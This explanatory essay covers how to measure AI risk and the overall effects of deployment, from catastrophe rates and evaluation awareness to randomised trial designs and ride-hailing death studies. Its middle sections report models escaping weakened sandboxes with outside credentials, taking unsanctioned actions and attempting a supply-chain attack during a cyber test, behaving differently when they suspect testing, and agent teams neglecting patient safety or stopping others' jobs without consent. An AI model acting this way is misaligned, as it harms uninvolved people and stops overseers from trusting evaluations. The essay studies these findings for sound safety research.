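Assuming that failures are independent is also optimistic. A misaligned model might behave well until it gained access to a particular kind of system. Billions of ordinary conversations would then provide no evidence of how it would act with that access. Once the situation arose, many copies could act in the same way at once.

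Measuring a system's overall effect on society can also miss the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. If a system brought a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe every year, a country that adopted it would still have a 77 per cent chance of going five years without one. Its statistics for those years could look just like those of a country where the risk was zero.

### How reliable people are at avoiding disaster

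People set a high standard here. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the American rate of about one road death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, about one decision in 10 billion is fatal. The post makes similar estimates for other work:

- Airlines had about 40 million flights a year before the pandemic and only a handful of fatal crashes. With 100 chances per flight for the pilot to crash, that is roughly one fatal mistake in a billion chances.
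- Cosmetic surgery on healthy patients kills about 1 in 300,000. With 200 chances per operation to kill the patient, that is one in 60 million.

For comparison, the post cites a text-generating model that still failed about once in 33,000 attempts after researchers had made it unusually reliable. That figure and the post's remark that self-driving cars seemed stuck in testing are now old, but the post's distinction between performing well on average and never failing badly still holds.

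The human figures depend heavily on the assumed number of decisions. With one potentially fatal decision per mile instead of 100, the drivers' figure becomes one in 100 million. Commenters under the post objected that drivers correct most of their mistakes before anyone gets hurt, and that engineers have spent a century making roads and cars more forgiving. Surgery was once far deadlier, and surgeons became reliable through better tools, training and procedures. So people seem reliable partly because of the systems around them, and an AI doing the same job may make mistakes that those systems were not designed to catch.

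The closest human equivalent to a misaligned system is someone who deliberately causes a disaster at work. According to a reply under the post, there were eight pilot suicides in about a billion commercial flights over fifty years, or one in 125 million. An automatic pilot would need about 375 million flights without a deliberate crash to show that it was at least as trustworthy. Even then, the comparison would understate the risk from the automatic pilot, because every copy of a model has the same training, whereas one pilot's despair has no effect on the pilot of the next plane.

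### Rates of misaligned behaviour

Because catastrophes are too rare to count, developers count milder misbehaviour in situations designed to provoke it. Anthropic did this before it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable, the version for general use, is the same model with stronger safeguards.

In one test, Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate the model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

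If the test is fair, a fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent is a good reason to prefer the newer model. The scenarios were meant to provoke misbehaviour, so these rates do not estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary work. They also do not measure the chance of a catastrophe. Using them to judge that chance means assuming that severe misbehaviour falls along with mild misbehaviour, as Waymo assumes that deaths fall along with serious injuries.

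The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. The 95 per cent interval is roughly 11 to 35 per cent if the runs were independent.

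In one run, the model attempted a supply-chain attack against people who had no part in the test. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they trust. The fact that this happened at all matters more than its rate, because one such run is enough to show a developer that something is wrong, just as a few robotaxis driving past stopped school buses were enough to prompt a recall.

In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. An error rate does not directly produce such a rating. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues its case through a chain of claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little expected harm, and that severe misalignment affecting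 all of a model's behaviour would very likely have been noticed. It assesses safeguards against reversible and irreversible threats separately.

Mowshowitz complains that such ratings are "ultimately a function of vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides. He still tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low, and thinks most of the decisions made this way are good. Some judgement is unavoidable when direct measurement would take billions of trials. But he asks Anthropic to say in advance which result would change its rating for biological risk, and doing the same for misalignment would improve those ratings too.

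### When a model suspects a test

A misbehaviour rate measured in a test applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a narrower measure from Anthropic's own audit, which counts transcripts where the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge found this behaviour in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. The post mainly criticises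 Anthropic for doing little to estimate whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested could greatly lower its measured rate of misbehaviour. Suppose this suspicion guided Mythos 5.2's choices in 43 per cent of scenarios, and the model never used anything from outside the sandbox in those scenarios. All the misbehaviour would then come from the other 57 per cent, where the rate would be 5.4 per cent instead of 3.1. If suspicion had the same effect in 96 per cent of scenarios, the rate in the rest would be 78 per cent. The 43 and 96 per cent figures come from other tests, so neither result is an estimate of real behaviour. But if a developer reports only the 3.1 per cent, readers cannot tell which result is closer to the truth.

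A small experiment suggests that a model can cheat less when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment where they could cheat, then added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent of attempts, and Fable 5.1's fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, these figures cover a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

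Thinking that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

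A model may misbehave more in a test than in use if it thinks nothing in the test is real, and less if it thinks it is being graded. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree over whether newer models did better because of better training or greater awareness of the test. A lower rate of misbehavior is consistent with either explanation.

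Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible because the model may also mistake real use for a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model knew someone was watching.

### Groups of agents

Companies increasingly use teams of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Tests of one agent may not predict what a team will do, even when every member is a copy of the same model.

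*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. Each had to write a program that decides from hospital records which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

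No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Reaching 95 per cent meant treating 27 of them, which alone would bring the average cost to $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

Teams of agents gave up more of the safety goal than single agents did. With a model called Mythos Preview, the teams' programs detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs, so they missed about 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 and 1 for two less capable models.

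A second task was to build a news recommender where the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So neither a good result from a single agent nor a small gap on one task reliably predicts how a team will behave on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. Controlling for those three behaviours removed 84 per cent of the gap. The link was weaker for the recommender, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

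The researchers did not assign these behaviours, so the statistics alone can't establish the cause. However, an experiment that changed how the teams were organised supports the same explanation. Putting one coder in charge of the whole program's safety, and having the manager write a safety specification, reliably brought the teams back to the single agents' level on the sepsis task. Having agents review each other's code did not, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models may behave differently.

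A per-use comparison could detect this failure by counting missed sepsis cases per patient for the finished program. Checking each coder's section separately would miss it, because every section could do what the manager had asked.

The agents in that experiment at least had the same goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that work for different people who share a scarce resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared one agent serving everyone with a team of agents, one per person, that could message each other. The table gives results for two Claude models in three of the settings.

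| Setting and measure | Opus 5: one shared agent | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one shared agent | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for adding code to a project: value added before the deadline, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Full clinic, with facts spread over several calls: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

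In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one person made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medicine. The shared agent honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but had it in view only 47 to 67 per cent of the time when ordering.

Agents also left the work to each other. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Some models from OpenAI and Alibaba instead often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent. Episodes where they did so usually had a higher total score than other episodes of the same scenario, so the total alone would not show the effect on those people.

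Better rules can close the gap. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on everything they heard raised the success rate of Opus 5's separate agents from 71 to 95 per cent. The shared agent succeeded 84 per cent of the time without those instructions. However, Paliskara and colleagues note that a shared workspace may have nobody who can set such rules. Neither study compared the agents with teams of people, and people sharing a budget sometimes do badly too.

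Agents can also cause trouble without working together. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave 50 GPT agents a choice of roads and a tip about which to take. Adding one sentence, which warned that others might follow the tip, made the agents crowd onto one road and leave the other nearly empty. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. An agent tested alone would have had an empty road whichever it chose. Ezaki and colleagues conclude that when agents share resources, evaluators should test populations of them and report who is made worse off.

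### Structural risk

People usually divide AI's dangers into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where a person uses it to do wrong. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and so on one careless engineer or one criminal. They proposed adding structural risk, which arises when a technology changes people's situation and incentives so that even competent, well-meaning people make dangerous choices.

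Their historical example is the railway. On one account of how the First World War began, interlocking train timetables meant European armies had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which left frightened governments little time to hold back. Counting derailments would not have revealed this danger, because the trains were running as intended. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

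A modern equivalent would be AI that could find hidden missiles and submarines. A country that feared losing its nuclear weapons to a first strike might feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve an AI system, so there would be no output to count as an error. Measuring the overall effect would be almost as hard, because there is no world without the technology to compare with ours. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this scenario is.

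Structural causes, such as competitive pressure, can also contribute to harm that an error rate does detect. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned that braking off because they feared an oversensitive system would look bad next to competitors' cars. At the time, a new chief executive was reportedly considering closing the unit. The death would appear in any per-use record as one fatal crash, but preventing another meant changing both the car and the pressure on its engineers.

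Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the danger would remain if one person had behaved differently. After an avalanche, it may be more useful to know why the slope was so steep than what set it off. This is a good test, but underlying causes are easy to find after the event. The Uber explanation is convincing because investigators could confirm that the engineers had switched off the brakes. A story that links AI to war through six plausible steps has the same weakness as the one that linked television to divorce.

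The speedup of AI research may be an overall effect of AI that people can measure. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI has sped up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. The estimate measures an overall effect because it compares research with and without AI help. Faster progress could be dangerous even if every piece of that work is free of errors, because it may leave less time to make the next model safe, and competition makes it hard for one company to slow down alone.

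### How much the word "safety" should cover

The word "safety" may stop being useful if it includes war, unemployment and the pace of research. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces how its meaning has widened. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 to describe how ideas about harm expand to cover new kinds of cases and milder ones. For example, "bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a less powerful one. It now also covers adults, single incidents and online messages.

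Safety engineers have usually used "safety" to mean freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. In discussions of AI, the word has come to cover systemic injustice, human extinction and users' emotional wellbeing. John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, said that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the US workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination and retrain workers who had lost their jobs.

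Both worry that a team responsible for every bad outcome can't put any of them first, and that if fairness belongs to the safety team, the ethics team and the government, each may leave it to the others, like the coders who never tested the finished sepsis program. Vagueness about what counts as safety also helps companies. Fearnley and Habli warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety.

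Fearnley and Habli also give the counterargument. The older definition was developed for machines with limited reach, such as power stations, which engineers could largely seal off from the rest of society. Applied strictly to a chatbot with millions of users, it would leave out real harms that the older machines could not have caused. A wider definition can make discussion clearer if it requires developers to state which harms they have considered, for whom, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. Fearnley and Habli don't decide whether widening the definition is progress on balance, but they ask everyone to say which definition they are using.

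The objection is much stronger against adding new kinds of harm than against counting indirect causes of familiar ones. The 160 extra crashes in the made-up region injure people in the ordinary sense, and so does a delayed ambulance, so even the strictest safety engineer could count both without redefining harm. A regulator can therefore keep a short list of harms, such as death, injury and property damage, and still ask how a system changes their total.

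This also makes it easier to assign responsibility. A developer can answer for its system's error rate because it can change the software. A transport authority is better placed to answer for how much people drive, and a professional body for how many juniors its members train. A loss of political influence doesn't fit on the short list, but a government could still make someone responsible for tracking it without calling it a safety problem.

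## Measuring the overall effect of a deployment

A transport authority accountable for the number of crashes in its region needs to know how many there would have been without the AI system. Researchers usually answer such questions with a randomised trial, which assigns people at random to get the system or go without it. Any later difference between the two groups is due either to the system or to chance. This works well for a painkiller, because one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient's headache, but it can fail for an AI system that also affects people in the group without it.

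Suppose a tax office introduces an AI system that helps people fill in their returns, and most people start using it. The office then closes its telephone helpline, so people who don't use the system make more mistakes than before. A trial would find far fewer mistakes among users than among non-users, but part of that gap would exist only because the helpline had closed. Statisticians call it *interference* when one person's use of a system changes the outcomes of others, including people who don't use it.

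In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) explain that an ordinary trial is misleading in two ways when some people gain at others' expense. First, the comparison group does worse than it would have without the programme, which makes the programme look better than it is. Even a programme that did nothing except harm the comparison group would look like a success. Second, the trial doesn't count the comparison group's losses as harm done by the programme.

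### Direct, indirect, total and overall effects

Vaccine researchers have long worked on this problem. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* (Halloran, 2024) traces it to a 1916 treatise by Ronald Ross, who separated events that depend on how many people are already affected, such as infection, from events that don't. A person's risk of catching a disease is their number of contacts, times the chance of transmission per contact, times the share of those contacts who are infectious. A vaccine lowers the chance of transmission per contact for the person who receives it. Mass vaccination also lowers the share of contacts who are infectious, which protects unvaccinated people.

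In 2008, the statisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran formally defined four effects for such cases. Coverage, *c*, is the share of people who use the system. *U*(*c*) is the average harm per user at that coverage, *N*(*c*) is the average harm per non-user, and *N*(0) is the average harm per person when nobody uses the system. In the tax example, everyone makes 10 errors per 1,000 returns before the system arrives. At 80 per cent coverage, users make 8 errors per 1,000 returns and non-users make 20.

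| Effect | Formula | Tax example, errors per 1,000 returns |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | *U*(*c*) − *N*(*c*) | 8 − 20 = −12 |
| Indirect | *N*(*c*) − *N*(0) | 20 − 10 = +10 |
| Total | *U*(*c*) − *N*(0) | 8 − 10 = −2 |
| Overall | *cU*(*c*) + (1 − *c*)*N*(*c*) − *N*(0) | 10.4 − 10 = +0.4 |

Users make 8 errors per 1,000 returns, which is 60 per cent fewer than the 20 that non-users make and 20 per cent fewer than the 10 that users made before. But users file 80 per cent of returns and non-users file the other 20 per cent, so the overall rate is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 20 = 10.4, which is worse than the original 10. In a town that files 100,000 returns, users make 640 errors and non-users make 400, so the total rises from 1,000 to 1,040.

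Despite its name, the "total effect" describes only the people who use the system. The overall effect includes everyone, and it equals the indirect effect plus *c* times the direct effect, where *c* is the share of people who use the system. A trial comparing users with non-users measures only the direct effect, so it can't determine the overall effect unless the indirect effect is zero.

The answer also changes as the system spreads. Suppose users make 8 errors however widely the system is used, while non-users' error rate rises linearly as more people switch and the office cuts its other services.

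| Coverage | Users' errors | Non-users' errors | Direct effect | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10 | – | 10 |
| 20% | 8 | 12.5 | −4.5 | 11.6 |
| 40% | 8 | 15 | −7 | 12.2 |
| 60% | 8 | 17.5 | −9.5 | 11.8 |
| 80% | 8 | 20 | −12 | 10.4 |
| 100% | 8 | – | – | 8 |

The system never improved and only the non-users got worse, so someone who repeated the trial every year would wrongly conclude that the system kept getting better. The average is worst at about 40 per cent coverage and drops below 10 once coverage passes 84 per cent. If a tenth of people can never switch, perhaps because they have no internet connection, the average settles at 9.3, which is better than 10, but those people make more than twice as many errors as before.

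Vaccines usually produce the opposite pattern. In a 1980s trial in Matlab, Bangladesh, women and children received either a cholera vaccine or a placebo. A later analysis, which Halloran describes, grouped nearly 122,000 people into 700 neighbourhoods with different coverage, mostly between 20 and 80 per cent. As coverage rose, the vaccine's direct effect generally shrank, until it no longer seemed significant at high coverage. The indirect effect grew, because vaccinated people protected their unvaccinated neighbours. If the trial had covered only the neighbourhoods with the highest coverage, researchers might have dismissed the vaccine where it did the most good. Robotaxis could follow a similar pattern, since a robotaxi that avoids other drivers' mistakes also protects people who never ride in one.

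### The direct effect and the per-use comparison

The direct effect is the closest of the four to a per-use comparison, because both compare having the system with not having it and hold everyone else's behaviour fixed. The main trial of the Pfizer vaccine against Covid-19 recorded 8 cases in the vaccinated group and 162 in a placebo group with almost the same amount of follow-up. The vaccine's efficacy, one minus the ratio of the two rates, was therefore 95 per cent. Waymo calculates its reduction in crashes the same way.

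A per-use comparison measures harm per use, while the direct effect measures harm per person. If people with a self-driving car have 40 per cent fewer crashes per mile than non-users but travel twice as far, they have 20 per cent more crashes per person. The direct effect also includes whatever else happens to users, such as the mistakes they make when the system is down.

The comparison groups can differ as well. The direct effect compares users with non-users in the same place at the same time, whereas a human baseline may come from another city or an earlier year. In the tax example, the system has a 20 per cent advantage over a baseline from before its arrival and a 60 per cent advantage over today's non-users. A developer could report either figure as a comparison with people. The earlier baseline is fairer here, because the system has made today's non-users do worse.

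### Varying coverage at random

To estimate all four effects, researchers need two-stage randomisation, which means randomly assigning different levels of coverage to different places and then randomly choosing which people in each place get the system. The best-known example tested a job-search programme in France, in which the government paid private agencies to help young graduates who had been out of stable work for at least six months. Each graduate in the programme got a dedicated adviser, who was supposed to meet them every week. The agency received its full fee only if the graduate found a lasting job and was still employed six months later.

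Crépon and colleagues randomly assigned each of 235 local job markets a share of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. In each market, they offered the programme to that share of eligible job seekers, chosen at random. They could then compare two groups of graduates who were not offered the programme: those in areas where others were offered it, and those in areas where nobody was.

J-PAL, a network of economists who run such trials, summarises the results for nearly 30,000 graduates. After eight months, graduates who were offered the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than nearby graduates who were not offered it. But those neighbours were 2.1 points less likely to have one than graduates in areas without the programme. Compared with graduates in those areas, people who got the offer were therefore only about 0.4 points more likely to have a long-term job,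 a difference too small to distinguish from zero. By twelve months, even their advantage over their neighbours had gone.

Researchers running an ordinary trial would have reported the 2.5 points as a success. In an area where half the graduates got the offer, these averages imply an overall effect of −2.1 + 0.5 × 2.5, a drop of about 0.85 points. The estimates are too imprecise to show that employment really fell, but they give no sign that the programme created jobs on balance. An AI tool that improves job applications could have the same effect, since users would get interviews ahead of non-users while the number of vacancies stayed the same.

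Only 35 per cent of the graduates offered the programme enrolled. If the offer had no effect on the rest, enrolling raised a graduate's chance of a job by about 7 percentage points relative to their neighbours (2.5 / 0.35). So the advisers probably did help their clients. But graduates who turned the offer down faced the same stronger competition as those who never got one, which is why the average gain for the whole group was nearly zero.

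Displacement was worst where jobs were scarce. In the most competitive markets, graduates in programme areas who did not get the offer were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a long-term job than graduates in areas without the programme. Displacement was also stronger where graduates competed mainly with other graduates in the study. Elsewhere, some of the loss probably fell on less educated job seekers, for whom Crépon and colleagues had no data, so even this unusually careful study may have missed some of the people affected.

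Two-stage randomisation assumes that people affect each other within an area but not between areas, an assumption Halloran calls partial interference. This is plausible for flu in separate villages but less so for a chatbot. When programmers stopped posting answers on Stack Overflow, programmers everywhere lost them, including programmers in any region a trial might have chosen for comparison. If people influence each other mainly through their contacts, researchers can define coverage among those contacts instead of within an area. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* describes this approach for people who use drugs. It requires a map of who knows whom, which is expensive and intrusive to collect.

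The design also needs many places. People in one city share its weather, employers and hospitals, so their outcomes are correlated and each additional person from that city adds less information. If the correlation between two people in the same place is only 0.01, a million people in 20 cities provide about as much information as 2,000 independent people. Spreading the same million over 200 towns raises that to nearly 20,000. Crépon and colleagues had 235 areas and still couldn't tell whether displacement grew with coverage, as their theory predicted it would. Halloran, who helped to define the method, knew of no vaccine trial that had used both stages.

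A cheaper design gives the system to everyone eligible in some places and to nobody in others. In Senegal, researchers randomly assigned 20 villages to flu vaccine or polio vaccine for children, and fieldworkers visited homes every week to check everyone for flu, vaccinated or not. In the trial's second year, children who received flu vaccine had 53 per cent less flu than children who received polio vaccine, and the villages assigned flu vaccine had 36 per cent less flu overall than the other villages. This design lets researchers estimate the overall effect, which is what a government deciding whether to pay for the vaccine most needs to know. Estimating the direct effect requires further assumptions, because families who accept a vaccine may differ from those who refuse it.

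In the third year, the vaccine did not match most of the flu in the villages, and the trial found no significant benefit even for vaccinated children. An estimate of overall effect therefore applies to a particular place and time. For AI, it also applies to a particular version of the system, which may be obsolete before the trial ends.

### Staggered roll-outs

Companies seldom let researchers choose where a product launches, but they often launch it in some cities before others. Researchers can then use the later cities to estimate what would have happened in the earlier ones without the product. Suppose road deaths fall from 200 to 190 in cities where a service has launched and from 200 to 184 in cities still waiting for it. The launch cities had 6 more deaths than they would have had with the same decline as the waiting cities. This comparison estimates the overall effect of launching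 because it counts every road death in the cities, so researchers don't need to know which of the dead had used the service.

The method assumes that, without the launch, deaths in both groups would have changed by the same amount. But companies choose cities that suit them, such as rich or fast-growing ones, where deaths may already have been changing differently. Researchers can check whether deaths in the two groups moved together before the launch. If they did, that is reassuring but doesn't prove that they would have continued to do so. Late in the roll-out, cities that already have the service serve as the comparison for the newest ones. If the effect is still growing in those earlier cities, the estimate can have the wrong sign.

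Choosing the launch order at random removes the bias from the company's choice of cities. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge design, and *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026) proposes it for schools that would object to never getting the software. It has little downside when a supplier can't serve everyone at once anyway. During the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, researchers traced each patient's contacts and those people's contacts, then randomly assigned each group to be vaccinated immediately or after 21 days. From the tenth day on, there were no cases among the people vaccinated immediately and 16 in the groups that had to wait. A three-week delay was enough because the vaccine acted quickly and had a large effect. The same approach wouldn't detect a shortage of senior lawyers, which would take a decade to appear, because no company will delay half its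 launches for that long.

### Uber, Lyft and road deaths

Ride-hailing is the best-studied example of how much a roll-out comparison can establish. Uber and Lyft could reduce road deaths by giving drunk people another way home, or increase them by causing more driving. Economists using American data have reached opposite conclusions about the net effect.

In *The Cost of Convenience*, Barrios, Hochberg and Yi (2020) used entry dates supplied by the two companies to compare fatal crashes in each city before and after the first service arrived. They allowed for each city's earlier trend and for changes in population and income. Deaths rose by about 3 per cent, among pedestrians as well as people in vehicles. Drivers also covered more miles on main roads, burned more fuel and lost more time in traffic, and new car registrations rose by 3 per cent.

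The increase in deaths was concentrated in large cities and in cities where more people had used public transport. That fits a survey that Barrios and colleagues cite, in which only 39 per cent of people in seven metropolitan areas said that without ride-hailing they would have driven, shared a car or taken a taxi. The increase lasted for at least three years after a service arrived, and the researchers found no fall in deaths involving drunk drivers.

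Anderson and Davis (2021), in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, had better information about use. Uber gave them monthly trip counts for census tracts, neighbourhoods of about 4,000 people, from July 2012 to the end of 2016. They first used entry dates, as earlier work had. Some of their eight estimates were positive and some negative, and none differed significantly from zero. When they replaced entry dates with trip counts, they found that ride-hailing at its 2019 level reduced alcohol-related deaths by 6.1 per cent and all road deaths by 4.0 per cent.

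The entry date explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in use between neighbourhoods and months. It doesn't distinguish a city with a thousand rides a week from one with a million. As a rough guide, a study that relies on the entry date needs more than 30 times as much data to detect the same effect as one that measures use directly (1 / 0.03 is about 33). This is a good explanation for why studies based on entry dates disagreed on whether deaths rose, fell or stayed the same.

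Measurement noise explains less well why Barrios and colleagues found a clear rise in deaths, because noise usually hides an effect instead of reversing it. They had also measured intensity of use by the number of Google searches for terms such as "Uber" and "Lyft", and still found that deaths increased with use. Searches are a crude measure, but they reflect differences between cities that entry dates don't.

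Anderson and Davis have the stronger evidence. The fall in deaths was concentrated at night and at weekends, when people are most likely to drive home drunk. There was no change during the day, when extra traffic should have caused more crashes. Before Uber existed, alcohol-related deaths had not fallen more in the places where its use later grew fastest. But Uber's growth wasn't random, and the neighbourhoods where it grew fastest may have been changing in other ways that affected driving at night. The method compares places where use grew at different speeds, so it can't detect harm that ride-hailing caused equally in all of them.

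The paper's abstract calls the 4.0 per cent figure a reduction in total American road deaths, but it corresponds to deaths in the half of the country's neighbourhoods with the most Uber trips. The estimate behind it is 494 lives saved in 2019, which is 4 per cent of about 12,350 deaths. The United States averaged about 34,000 road deaths a year over the period of the paper's crash data, so the national reduction would be closer to 1.4 per cent. The abstract of a later version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities*, more clearly reports a 5.4 per cent reduction "in areas where it operates".

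### Measuring use, and who holds the data

The dispute shows that an estimate of overall effect depends heavily on whether researchers measure the amount of use. For an AI system, the equivalent of an entry date is the day a school buys a licence or a company releases a chatbot. Accelerate, which has given grants to 10 groups using AI learning tools in American schools, reports a wide gap between schools' intended and actual use, even with the same tool. In one literacy project, 98.5 per cent of eligible students registered. A researcher who counted registrations would treat nearly all eligible students as users, including any who never opened the tool again.

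Usually only the company knows how much people use its product and where. Uber's staff made the final decision on what data Anderson and Davis received. Uber also rescaled the trip counts to conceal the true numbers. It left out New York and Seattle because both cities publish detailed figures that would have let the researchers work out the scale, so the best study of ride-hailing deaths omits the country's largest city. Anderson and Davis received no money for the research, and there is no sign that Uber chose the data to get a particular answer. But a company that wanted to influence a result could do so by choosing which researchers get data and which cities the data cover.

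A dispute like this would be easier to settle if both teams could analyse the same records. A robotaxi company's records would include the miles driven with and without passengers in each district each month. A chatbot company's might be the number of conversations by region and broad purpose, without the text. A national statistics office could hold the data and give competing teams access, as many already do with tax and medical records. Companies would object that rivals might learn where they were growing, but delaying access by a year or two would remove most of the data's commercial value without much reducing its usefulness for research.

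### Withdrawal tests

A *withdrawal test* measures how people perform without a system they normally use. It can reveal deskilling and dependence that stay hidden while the system is running. The most informative version measures performance before people get the system, while they have it, and after they lose it.

Suppose a group of radiographers correctly classify 80 per cent of scans before they get an AI system, 90 per cent with it and 70 per cent after it is removed. The 20-point drop at the end measures how much they now depend on the system and how much accuracy a hospital would lose in an outage. Only 10 of those points are the system's benefit, and the other 10 come from the radiographers' own decline. A test that began after the system arrived would record only the drop from 90 to 70 and make the system look twice as valuable as it is. The colonoscopy study in Poland could raise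 the question of deskilling only because it had detection rates from before the AI arrived.

This comparison assumes that the mix of patients, the workload and other conditions stayed the same between measurements. Testing a second group that never had the system would help rule out such changes. Researchers should also withdraw the system on randomly chosen days, since managers may otherwise pick quiet ones. They should repeat the test after a few weeks, because people who are only out of practice may recover quickly. The main drawback is that some people will get worse service during the test. Where a mistake could kill someone, a hospital can run the test on stored scans with known answers.

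Switching a system off does not restore the world as it was before. If the tax office turned off its AI system for a month, the old helpline would still be closed, and former users would probably make at least as many errors as the non-users. The test would show how much the town now relies on the system, but not whether adopting it was right.

Researchers can also study a deployment's effect by looking at whole cities where it was withdrawn. The epidemiologist Christopher Morrison and colleagues (2017) looked for changes in crashes when Uber stopped and later resumed service in Las Vegas, Reno, San Antonio and Portland. Anderson and Davis describe the results as mixed. Alcohol-related crashes dropped in Portland when Uber came back, but not in the other three cities. Four cities are too few to average out local events, and a short stoppage gives people little time to change their habits.

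### Following people for years

Loneliness, lost skills and stunted careers can take years to develop, so researchers have to follow the same people for that long. A long-term cohort study can measure harm per person and detect whether a small group suffers most of it. If the researchers only observe who uses the system, they have to assume they can adjust for the differences between users and non-users. That assumption is doubtful when lonely people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot.

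Randomising people at the start solves this problem, but the groups then tend to become more alike. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* proposes following pupils through high school and beyond. It would assign whole classes or schools to each group, so that pupils with AI don't share its help with those without, and use the software's logs to record how much each pupil uses it. But pupils in the comparison group could still use a chatbot at home. If 90 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other use similar tools, the trial will measure only about 30 per cent of the effect of using AI. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations would appear as 0.06, which few trials could detect.

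People also drop out of studies. If a study loses 10 per cent of its participants every year, only 53 per cent remain after six years, and those who leave may be the ones doing worst.

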